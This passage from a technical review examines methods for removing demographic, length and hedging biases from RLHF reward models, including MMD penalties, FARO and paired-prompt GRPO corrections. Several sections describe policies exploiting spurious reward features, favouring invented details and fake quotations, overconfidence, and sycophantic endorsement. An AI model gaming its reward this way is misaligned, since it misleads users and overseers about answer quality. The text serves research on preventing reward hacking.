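Both penalties lowered the overall average. Smaller rewards alone probably do not explain the drop, because a policy that had only learned less from its reward model should have stayed closer to the starting model's 0.171. A less decisive policy could still explain it, because its log-odds, and therefore its coefficients, would all be smaller.

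On explicit questions, neither penalty brought bias below the starting model's level. The starting model's average coefficient was 0.007, compared with 0.009 for each penalty and 0.018 for the model trained without a penalty. Even the largest explicit coefficient, 0.032, moves a 50% chance by less than one percentage point. The penalty should have acted most directly on these questions, because they contain words from the training keyword list, such as "female" and "Asian", but there was almost no bias to remove.

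Nearly all of the measured improvement therefore comes from the name-based questions, and most of it concerns age. Age accounts for 64% of marginal matching's gain over the unpenalised policy on these questions. Under conditional matching, the improvement on age was larger than the total improvement, because the gender coefficient rose from 0.181 to 0.264. For a person with a 50% chance of "yes", that increases the gender effect from 4.5 to 6.6 percentage points.

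Both versions of the benchmark state age as a number, yet the starting model's age coefficient was 35 times larger on the name-based questions. Some other difference between the two sets of prompts, or in the analysis, must be responsible. Tamkin and colleagues found the opposite for race and non-binary gender in Claude 2, where explicit labels had larger effects than names.

It is also unclear how Wang and colleagues summarised each attribute. The mixed-effects model has four coefficients for race and two for gender, but the table has only one number per attribute. All the numbers are positive, so they are probably absolute values. If the researchers averaged the coefficients before taking absolute values, a bias in favour of one race could have cancelled a bias against another. They give no error bars and don't say which penalty weight produced the table.

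Marginal matching did better overall, even though Discrim-Eval describes people in the prompt, where marginal matching misses many shortcuts. Its advantage came almost entirely from gender. Conditional matching had the lower race coefficient, and the two were close on age. Without repeated training runs, a difference on one attribute is weak evidence for choosing between them.

To check general quality, Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 HH-RLHF test queries and had GPT-4o compare each penalised policy's responses with those of the unpenalised policy. They plot the win rates for several penalty weights without giving numbers, and describe the penalty's effect on general utility as "minimal". With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the test could detect a moderate loss of quality, but it could not show whether the yes-or-no decisions got better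 or worse.

### What the demographic bins contain

The penalty can remove a demographic effect only if the bins separate texts by demographic group, and keywords do this poorly. Wang and colleagues use "old" as a keyword for the elderly, "white" for white people and "native" for indigenous people, but a search for these words would also match "old car", "white wine" and "native speaker". If the search splits words at hyphens, it also counts "a 30-year-old" as elderly. Some keywords are doubtful even when they describe a person. Wang and colleagues use "sophisticated" for middle age, and "gay" and "lesbian" for a non-binary gender.

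Irrelevant matches weaken the penalty. Suppose a share m of the texts in each of two bins has nothing to do with demographics, and these texts have the same score distribution in both bins. The squared MMD is then (1 − m)² times what it would be without them, so if half of the matches are irrelevant, the penalty falls to a quarter. If the irrelevant texts have different score distributions in the two bins, the penalty also pushes the reward model to equalise scores for unrelated subjects.

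A text that mentions only one attribute belongs to none of the 60 combinations. For example, a question from "a woman buying a house" states a gender but no age or race. Allowing "not stated" as a value of each attribute would require 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 bins. Wang and colleagues describe each of the 12 keyword groups as a bin, then multiply the number of groups for each attribute to get 60, but they don't explain where incomplete texts go. The filter also accepted words for nationality and religion, such as "american" and "church", so some examples may mention no age, gender or race. A text that mentions both men and women could belong to several bins.

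These choices matter because each bin already holds few training pairs. If every pair had a complete label and the pairs were spread evenly, each bin would hold about 530, but the real distribution would be far less even. Conversations about middle-aged, non-binary indigenous people are presumably rare in HH-RLHF, yet the penalty gives every pair of bins the same weight.

Even if the labels were accurate, the bins would still differ in topic. Texts that mention children may ask about homework, while texts that mention the elderly may ask about medicine. A reward model could score these subjects differently for legitimate reasons, or because of prompt offsets that don't affect the policy. The appendix outlines an alternative that would avoid this by replacing the demographic terms in a prompt with placeholders and filling them with different combinations, so that the same request appears in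 several bins. However, the main account of the experiment describes only the keyword filter.

### Constraining average preference probabilities

Choi and colleagues call their method FARO, for fairness aware reward optimization. They apply the constraint to the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's actual choice,

p = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

and compare its average across demographic groups. A developer can choose one of three constraints:

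- **Demographic parity:** the average of p must be nearly the same in every group.
- **Equalised odds:** the averages must nearly match among pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, and separately among pairs that it ranks wrongly.
- **A conditional version:** the averages must nearly match among pairs with the same value of an "unrestricted" attribute, which may legitimately influence the answer. In a tutoring system, this could be age, while gender remains restricted.

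Choi and colleagues call the conditional version counterfactual fairness, but it compares groups and involves no counterfactual texts.

The developer sets a tolerance, such as two percentage points, instead of a fixed penalty weight. Training raises the weight on any constraint that the reward model violates. FARO limits the number of constraints by comparing every group with one reference group, so 60 groups need 59 comparisons instead of 1,770. However, two non-reference groups may differ from each other by as much as the sum of their tolerances.

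Because p depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, any offset the prompt adds to both scores cancels, which it would not do in an MMD penalty on raw scores. But FARO matches only the averages of p across groups, although the paper describes the constraint as ensuring that p is independent of the group, which is a stronger condition. FARO would therefore miss a difference in spread that an MMD penalty on p with a suitable kernel could detect. A reward model can also move towards parity by shrinking all its scores, since p then approaches 0.5 for every pair.

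Equal values of p across groups mean that the reward model predicts annotators' choices with equal confidence, not that it ignores demographics. Suppose annotators prefer technical answers for men and simplified ones for women, and the reward model learns both preferences with p = 0.8. The model then satisfies demographic parity while rewarding a stereotype. Matching score distributions could also miss this, because the preferred answers might have the same scores for both groups.

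FARO's equalised odds constraint is also weak because it conditions on whether the reward model ranks a pair correctly, not on the true outcome. Suppose p averages 0.8 on correctly ranked pairs and 0.3 on the others, both for pairs about men and for pairs about women. The model then satisfies the constraint even if it ranks 90% of the pairs about men correctly and only 60% of those about women.

### Main results for FARO

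On a standard employment prediction task, each version of FARO had the smallest violation of its own criterion. The demographic parity version reduced the gap between groups from 0.037 to 0.007. Its accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 87.7% for an unconstrained classifier.

For language models, Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a preference dataset with sociodemographic attributes, and tested them on BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark of social stereotypes. The table gives bias scores (lower is better) on BBQ's ambiguous questions, which don't contain enough information to choose between the people described.

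| Model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Bias fell in all nine comparisons, and changes in accuracy on the ambiguous questions ranged from −1.3 to +4.4 percentage points. However, each comparison is between the original language model's answers and the options the FARO reward model scored highest. Without results for a reward model trained on PRISM with no constraint, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the constraint and how much from the preference data.

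The researchers also had each reward model choose among ten sampled responses to each prompt from HolisticBias, a dataset whose prompts mention many demographic groups. With Gemma, the toxicity of the chosen responses was 19% to 46% of the direct-sampling level, depending on the constraint, compared with 71% for the baseline. With the other two models, FARO reduced toxicity by less than 10%. Low toxicity also doesn't ensure equal treatment, since a policy can be polite to everyone and still give some groups worse advice.

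### From a fair reward to a fair policy

Choi and colleagues state a theorem about what happens when the policy trains against a FARO reward model. If Δ is the largest gap between groups, their claim is

Δ(policy with FARO reward) ≤ Δ(policy with ordinary reward) + ε,

where ε covers the remaining error in meeting the constraint. Both policies must start from the same model and use the same KL coefficient β. The proof observes that a larger reward gap between two responses produces a larger gap in their probabilities. It then infers that a smaller group violation in the reward must produce a smaller one in the policy.

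This inference fails if the starting policy is itself biased. Suppose the policy outputs "yes" for 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and annotators prefer "yes" half the time for A and 9 times out of 13 for B. An ordinary reward model fitted to these choices gives "yes" no advantage for A and an advantage of 0.81 points for B. Training on this reward with β = 1 raises B's rate to 60% and closes the gap.

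The ordinary reward model's average p is 0.50 for A and 0.57 for B, so it fails strict demographic parity. Because annotators are evenly split on A, the average for A stays at 0.50 whatever the scores, and the average for B can match it only if "yes" has no advantage on B either. The policy trained on the FARO reward would therefore keep the original 20-point gap. The theorem needs a further condition on how the starting policy's bias relates to the reward's.

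A second result shows that the policy's gap can grow by at most √(2 · KL) during training, where KL is the policy's divergence from the starting model. This bound holds for any reward, fair or not, but it is uninformative once KL reaches 0.5, because the bound is then at least 1 and a gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1.

The experiments don't settle how the penalty affects demographic bias. In the BBQ and HolisticBias tests, the reward model selects answers directly, and no policy is trained. Choi and colleagues also vary β for Gemma to trace a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and they recommend values between 0.03 and 0.1, but this doesn't establish a general effect.

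### Matching rewards across paired prompts

Demir and colleagues first measured how demographics affect scores from a strong existing reward model in the Skywork series. They scored responses containing no demographic wording under pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. The same response scored 0.243 points higher on average when the prompt mentioned a white person than when it mentioned a Black person, and 0.236 points higher under a male prompt than under a female one.

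The white prompt's advantage was 0.331 points for responses written to it and 0.153 points for responses written to the Black prompt. The average, about 0.24, is a constant preference for the white prompt. Half the difference, about 0.09, is a bonus that a response receives under the prompt it was written to. For gender, this bonus is about 0.15.

Demir and colleagues train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and rewards each by its score relative to the others. The constant preference adds the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt, so it cancels out and only the bonus affects the policy. The policy therefore learns from the bonus to tailor its answers to race or gender.

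This measurement shows a weakness of matching raw scores. If responses to both prompts are otherwise equally good, the bonus raises both groups' average scores by the same amount, so the averages differ only by the harmless constant. An MMD penalty with a wide kernel would remove the constant but could leave the bonus.

Demir and colleagues therefore correct the policy instead of the reward model. Let x and x′ be prompts that differ only in a demographic term, with responses y and y′. A function τ rewrites a response for the other person, for example by changing "she" to "he". Their preferred method adds a correction that reduces

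½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])².

Each bracket compares two sets of answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. The rewriting follows fixed rules that, unlike a plain keyword search, leave phrases such as "White House", "Black Friday" and "white wine" unchanged, but it can't change names or subtler cues.

Suppose that, under a woman's prompt, the responses written for her average 5 points and the rewritten responses from the matching man's prompt average 6. With the chosen weight of 0.1, a response to the woman's prompt that scores 2 points above the others in its group gains 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2 points from this comparison. The method also lowers the reward for the man's better responses, so it could in principle close the gap partly by making good answers worse.

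The researchers built 2,582 prompt pairs to test for demographic bias, 1,636 about race and 946 about gender. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on prompts without demographic references, then trained it for 1,000 steps on pairs where race or gender should not matter. They compared ordinary GRPO with four ways of linking the two prompts in a pair, and checked general quality by scoring responses to prompts without demographic references.

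Ordinary GRPO increased both reward and bias. It ended with the largest gap on Discrim-Eval and lowered all four of the researchers' ratings of open-ended answers, which were for consistent substance, equal assumptions about ability, neutral tone and no unsolicited comments about identity. The preferred method had the highest overall rating and reached a similar reward on prompts without demographic information, so there is no sign that it equalised responses by making them all worse.

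One pair of prompts asked how to help a grandmother find a Medicare plan, with the grandmother described as white in one and Black in the other. After training with ordinary GRPO, the model recommended "culturally competent" support for the Black grandmother and suggested searching for a "Black Medicare navigator". After training with the preferred method, it gave ordinary advice about comparing plans in both cases.

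The correction slows the growth of bias, but every method still ended with more bias than the starting model, which was relatively unbiased but unhelpful. The ratings are also noisy. Three language models judged each response without seeing its counterpart, and their chance-corrected agreement was only fair.

A comparison of the methods shows why multiple-choice and yes-or-no benchmarks are insufficient. One alternative trained the policy to give similar next-word probabilities under the two prompts. The policy did well on these benchmarks but much worse in open-ended answers, where it inserted short demographic phrases. Ordinary GRPO also appeared unbiased on BBQ while its open-ended answers were deteriorating. Wang and colleagues' bias results come entirely from yes-or-no decisions, so they provide little evidence about whether the MMD penalty makes advice or explanations more even-handed.

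### When the attribute should matter

For some requests, an invariant reward model would be wrong. A prompt asking for notable female filmmakers needs different names from one asking for male filmmakers, and a patient's sex can change the assessment of a symptom. Demir and colleagues sorted their prompt pairs into three classes:

- **Invariant:** 1,737 pairs should receive equivalent answers, such as cooking instructions for a Black or a white user.
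- **Dependent:** 379 pairs need different answers, because the attribute changes the facts, a health risk or the resources available.
- **Agnostic:** 466 pairs allow either approach, such as advice before a blind date.

A language model assigned these labels under a policy that the researchers developed with domain experts. The researchers acknowledge that the labels reflect contestable judgements.

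A second experiment trained policies on a mix of invariant, dependent and demographic-free prompts but applied the correction only to the invariant pairs. On dependent prompts, ratings fell below the starting model's under ordinary GRPO but stayed close to them with the correction. The corrected policies also used relevant demographic information as much as the ordinary one did. On demographic-free prompts, they scored higher than the ordinary policy whether the judges used the criteria for invariant or for dependent answers.

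The benchmark results were less favourable. Difference Awareness contains some questions that require equal treatment and others where a legal or factual difference matters. On the equal-treatment questions, the preferred method kept its early accuracy while ordinary GRPO lost accuracy, but it did worse than ordinary GRPO on the questions that required a distinction. On Discrim-Eval, the gap grew as much with the correction as without it. Training on a mixture of prompts therefore weakened the benefit, and the policy still distinguished between groups somewhat too rarely.

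Choi and colleagues' conditional version allows exceptions by attribute, so a reward model can be allowed to depend on age but not on gender. But the same attribute can be relevant to some requests and not others, as sex is to a question about pregnancy symptoms but not to one about mortgages. Wang and colleagues' penalty uses keyword bins, so it treats both questions alike. Developers could restrict the MMD penalty to examples where the attribute is irrelevant, but they would need a relevance label for each example, which a keyword search can't provide.

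## Why a reward model with matched scores can still be exploited

The MMD penalty matches scores across values of Z on the responses in the preference data. It does not constrain the scores of new responses that the policy generates. On these, the score may depend on Z again, or the policy may learn to exploit a different feature that earns undeserved reward.

### When matching carries over to the policy

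Matching does protect the policy under ideal conditions. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the score is independent of Z among responses sampled from the starting policy π₀. The exact solution multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, exp(r/β), then normalises. Short and long responses have the same distribution of scores, so on average they get the same factor. If 10% of the policy's responses were long before training, 10% would still be long afterwards, whatever the value of β.

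This condition must hold for each prompt, but the penalty pools prompts. It must also hold for responses from the starting policy, and preference data often come from other models. Choi and colleagues needed a similar condition on the starting policy for their claim that a fairer reward produces a fairer policy.

Suppose that long responses in the preference data hedge more than short ones. Measure length and confidence in standard deviations from their averages, and let them be jointly normal with a correlation of −0.5. A reward model scores

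confidence + 0.5 × length.

In the training data, the length bonus exactly offsets the points that long responses lose by hedging, so scores have the same distribution at every length and the MMD is zero. Suppose that length and confidence are uncorrelated in the starting policy's responses. Each extra standard deviation of length then adds half a point to the score. Training with β = 1 raises the average length by half a standard deviation, and training with β = 0.1 raises it by five standard deviations. The penalty could have created this bonus, because a reward model that scored confidence alone would have given long training responses lower scores and so been penalized.

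Rare responses with high scores can also be exploited, because they barely change the MMD. Suppose one in 1,000 long responses scores 5 and every other response scores 0. The squared MMD between the scores of long and short responses is then only 0.000002. If half of the starting policy's responses are long, the high-scoring ones make up 0.05% of the total. Training with β = 0.5 multiplies their odds by about 22,000 and raises their share to 92%.

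Pooling prompts can hide a correlation between score and length that remains within prompts. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested a published correction that fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores. An MMD penalty with a wide kernel has a similar aim, since it equalises average scores across lengths over all prompts. The experiment used each of five reward models to select the highest-scoring of 64 responses to every prompt. On one set of prompts, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across the pooled prompts. But selection compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116, with the correlation changing sign for three models.

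The selected responses became slightly worse for two reward models and slightly better for two others. A correction from *One Bias After Another*, which compares long and short responses to the same prompt, brought the within-prompt correlation between score and length closer to zero for all five models. This supports measuring both relative to the prompt, as a centred MMD penalty would.

### A shorter but overconfident policy

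Removing one source of undeserved reward can also change how much a policy relies on others. *Reward Bias Substitution* is named after this effect. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a strong Skywork reward model, deducting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each penalty and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer and states how likely that answer is to be right.

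| | Before training | No deduction | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The AUROC is the probability that a correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than an incorrect one. With the largest deduction, the policy was wrong more often and slightly more confident, and its stated confidence was worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The policies trained without a deduction showed none of these changes, so the deduction caused them. The shorter answers would have seemed harmless from MMLU accuracy alone.

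The proposed explanation is that language models hedge and elaborate when they are uncertain, while reward models favour confident wording. A length penalty removes the hedging, and the confident wording that remains scores well. The researchers did not test this mechanism directly. Stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, so much of the damage may be overcorrection, where pressure to be brief makes answers worse. The 95% interval for accuracy is also wide, from 29% to 52%, and the experiment used one starting policy and one reward model.

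The experiment also used a much cruder length correction than the MMD penalty. Its deduction of eight points per 100 tokens is 80 times the largest per-token deduction Wang and colleagues tried, although the two reward models may use different scales. A fixed deduction rewards every cut, however short the answer already is, whereas matched scores create no overall reward for brevity, at least on the training responses. The experiment therefore shows that correcting for length can do harm elsewhere, but not how often an MMD penalty would.

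A length correction might also affect sycophancy. The same researchers analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. Rewarding brevity could therefore favour endorsement. In the training experiment, however, the deduction did not significantly change how often the policy abandoned an answer when the user challenged it.

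### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

*Reward Bias Substitution* compares the policies trained before and after a correction and distinguishes several outcomes. In a clean success, true quality rises and no other spurious feature changes. In a substitution, another spurious feature changes and quality does not rise. In an overcorrection, quality falls but no other spurious feature changes. The paper proves that no score computed on a fixed test set can always tell these outcomes apart, even if the test set includes the true quality of every response.

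The proof uses three features: length, confidence and quality. In the test set, all three are independent and normally distributed. The original reward is their sum, and the correction removes length, leaving confidence plus quality. These choices determine any benchmark result on this test set. But the effect on the policy depends on which features are correlated in the starting policy's responses, and the test set gives no information about those correlations.

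The original reward pushed the policy towards longer responses and the features correlated with length. Removing the length term reverses both effects, so the average of another feature changes by −ρ/β, where ρ is its correlation with length under the starting policy. The table shows four starting policies with β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
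|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Clean success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence in the middle two cases, so confidence falls instead of rising. The paper's definitions count a change in either direction, so a policy whose responses became shorter and less overconfident could count as "substitution" if quality did not rise. This use of the word is broader than its everyday meaning.

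The theorem shows that a benchmark can fail, but benchmarks can still be useful. The paper cites a study in which policies were trained against ten reward models of varying quality. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 after PPO. The theorem applies only when the test set differs from the starting policy's own responses. If the test set consists of those responses and β is known, one can estimate how the trained policy will behave by weighting each response by exp(r/β). This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely writes.

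The recommended test uses the reward models with and without the correction to shape a policy's output, either through a short reinforcement learning run or by picking the best of many samples. The developer then reports the change in true quality and in features that the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The researchers advise using at least two starting policies from different model families. They also advise reporting the spread of reward scores before and after the correction, since a change of scale also affects the policy.

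If quality falls, they suggest repeating the test with weaker versions of the correction, which for an MMD penalty would mean lowering λ. If some weaker version improves quality, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed something useful.

A second theorem states that these policy-level measurements are enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the outcomes are defined by the same measurements. In practice, true quality is hard to measure, and a clean result covers only the features on the developer's list.

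### How far the argument covers the MMD penalty

The paper surveys 30 methods for reducing bias in preference learning and finds that none has enough reported evidence to establish a clean success. Five lose quality in at least one setting. Twelve, including Wang and colleagues' CRM, come closest to a clean success. Another 13, including Li and colleagues' DIR and Ng and colleagues' CARD, remain undetermined.

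The researchers acknowledge that CRM with marginal matching lowered concept bias and raised sentiment accuracy on Yelp and IMDB after policy training. They object that Wang and colleagues gave no error bars and did not measure other spurious features in the policy's output, and that the penalty enforces only a necessary condition for invariance. On this evidence, CRM could be a clean success, a success with side effects or a harmful substitution. They do not mention the Amazon reviews, where marginal matching slightly lowered average accuracy. No method passed, so this classification is not a reason to prefer another method.

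The impossibility proof also applies to an MMD penalty. In the proof's test set, confidence plus quality is independent of length, so the corrected reward has exactly the same distribution at every length. A perfect penalty trained on such data could have produced this reward, and all four outcomes remain possible. The definitions of the outcomes and the recommended test still apply, because they refer to the policy's behaviour and not to how the developer changed the reward.

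The paper measures a reward model's reliance on length by a regression coefficient that holds the other listed features fixed. Subtracting a linear length term from the reward sets this coefficient to zero on the test set and leaves the other features' coefficients unchanged. An MMD penalty guarantees neither result. The reward "confidence + 0.5 × length" has matched scores in the earlier example, yet its coefficient on length is 0.5. Because the penalty acts during reward model training, it can also change the weight on confidence or any other feature, so substitution could begin inside the reward model before any policy trains against it.

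### Features that nobody has labelled

An MMD penalty needs a value of Z for every training response, so it can target only features that someone has thought of and can label. Existing reward models respond to many others. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an audit of the Skywork model from the length experiment, which rewrote responses without changing their length. Of 17 candidate features, ten raised the reward although a strong language model judged that they made the response worse. These ten included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. A string search could find triple spaces if anyone thought to look for them, but detecting an invented quotation requires checking facts.

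*One Bias After Another* found that well-known biases persist in five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a leading benchmark. When the researchers placed "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. An analyst could label this phrase, but people express doubt in many ways, and a penalty on one wording might not reduce the bias against others.

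One test for length bias compared incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems with correct ones in a concise and a wordy version. The wordy solutions averaged 477 words and the concise ones 171. The oldest reward model favoured wordy solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. A length penalty designed for the older problem would need to respond to bias in either direction. The MMD can in principle, because it does not depend on which group scores higher.

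The researchers also found that reward models favour or disfavour the writing styles of particular language models, and that the order of the answer options affects scores. Removing one direction from the representation reduced the biases about length, hedging and order, but not those about style and sycophancy. Style is also difficult to use as Z in an MMD penalty, because labelling it would require a classifier for each language model's prose, and the labels might also reflect differences in quality.

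Correcting for length alone can also reduce a reward model's accuracy on other benchmarks. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) weighted each training pair by its estimated effect on the easy, normal and hard parts of RM-Bench. Accuracy on the hard pairs, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted, rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points. They then tried weights of similar overall strength based only on length. The resulting model overshot, doing better on hard pairs than on easy ones, and lost much more accuracy on RewardBench 2.

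As a side effect, their main method reduced accuracy on easy pairs from 96.3% to 52.2% for harmless requests that sound dangerous. They traced much of this fall to a small class of training pairs in which annotators had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. The method had given these pairs less weight, so the reward model learned less about when refusing is wrong. An MMD penalty on length could cause similar harm, because refusals are usually short and equalising scores across lengths would tend to raise their scores.

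### Testing invariance by rewriting responses

Reber and colleagues' RATE, which compares each rewritten response with a second rewrite, comes closer to the definition of counterfactual invariance than comparing groups does. Let Re(y, z) be a language model's rewrite of response y that sets the feature to z. For a response that has the feature, the estimated effect on the reward is

r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0)).

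The first term is the score after removing the feature and putting it back, and the second is the score after removing it. For a response that lacks the feature, the order is reversed:

r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Neither formula includes the original response, so changes that every rewrite makes, such as corrected spelling, largely cancel. Prompt offsets also cancel because both texts answer the same prompt.

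RATE averages these differences, and the average would be zero for the sign-reversing reward model described earlier. Testing invariance would also require checking how much the individual differences vary.

Some of that variation comes from the rewriting itself. We can estimate how much by comparing independent rewrites that leave the feature unchanged. Suppose the individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and rewriting alone produces a standard deviation of 0.3. If the two sources are independent, the feature's effect has a standard deviation of √(0.5² − 0.3²) = 0.4 points across responses. The reward model is therefore not invariant, even if the average effect is zero.

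Wang, Yang, Ng, and their respective colleagues do not report this kind of test in their evaluations of MMD penalties. They measure policies' outputs, accuracy on preference pairs, or average rewards at different lengths. The closest precedent is Veitch and colleagues' experiment with BERT, where swapping a planted suffix produced an exact counterfactual for every review.

An equally exact test would be easy for the planted phrase "Yes, you are right", by scoring each response with and without it. Running the test on the trained policy's responses as well as the preference data would also show whether invariance had survived the change of distribution. For length, the result would depend on whether the rewriter cut padding or content.

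### The case for using the penalty anyway

Wang and colleagues measured policies after training and found that the targeted biases generally fell, so the gap between training responses and policy responses did not cancel the benefit in these experiments. Unmeasured side effects are possible, but leaving a known bias in place also has drawbacks, and a correction can be worthwhile even if it slightly changes another feature.

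A developer who finds a substitution can also add the new feature to the penalty, but combining features multiplies the number of bins. Twenty length bins, two values for an agreeing phrase and 60 demographic groups give 2,400 combinations, far more than the 256 responses in a batch from Wang and colleagues' length experiment. Nearly every bin would be empty or hold a single response.

Adding separate penalties for the three features needs only 82 bins, but it can miss biases that depend on a combination of features. Suppose short and long responses are equally common, and half of the responses at each length contain the agreeing phrase. A reward model could add a point to short responses with the phrase and long responses without it, and subtract a point from the rest. Scores would then have the same distribution with and without the phrase, and the same distribution at both lengths, so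 neither penalty would detect the bias. HSCIC would avoid the bins but still require a label for every feature.
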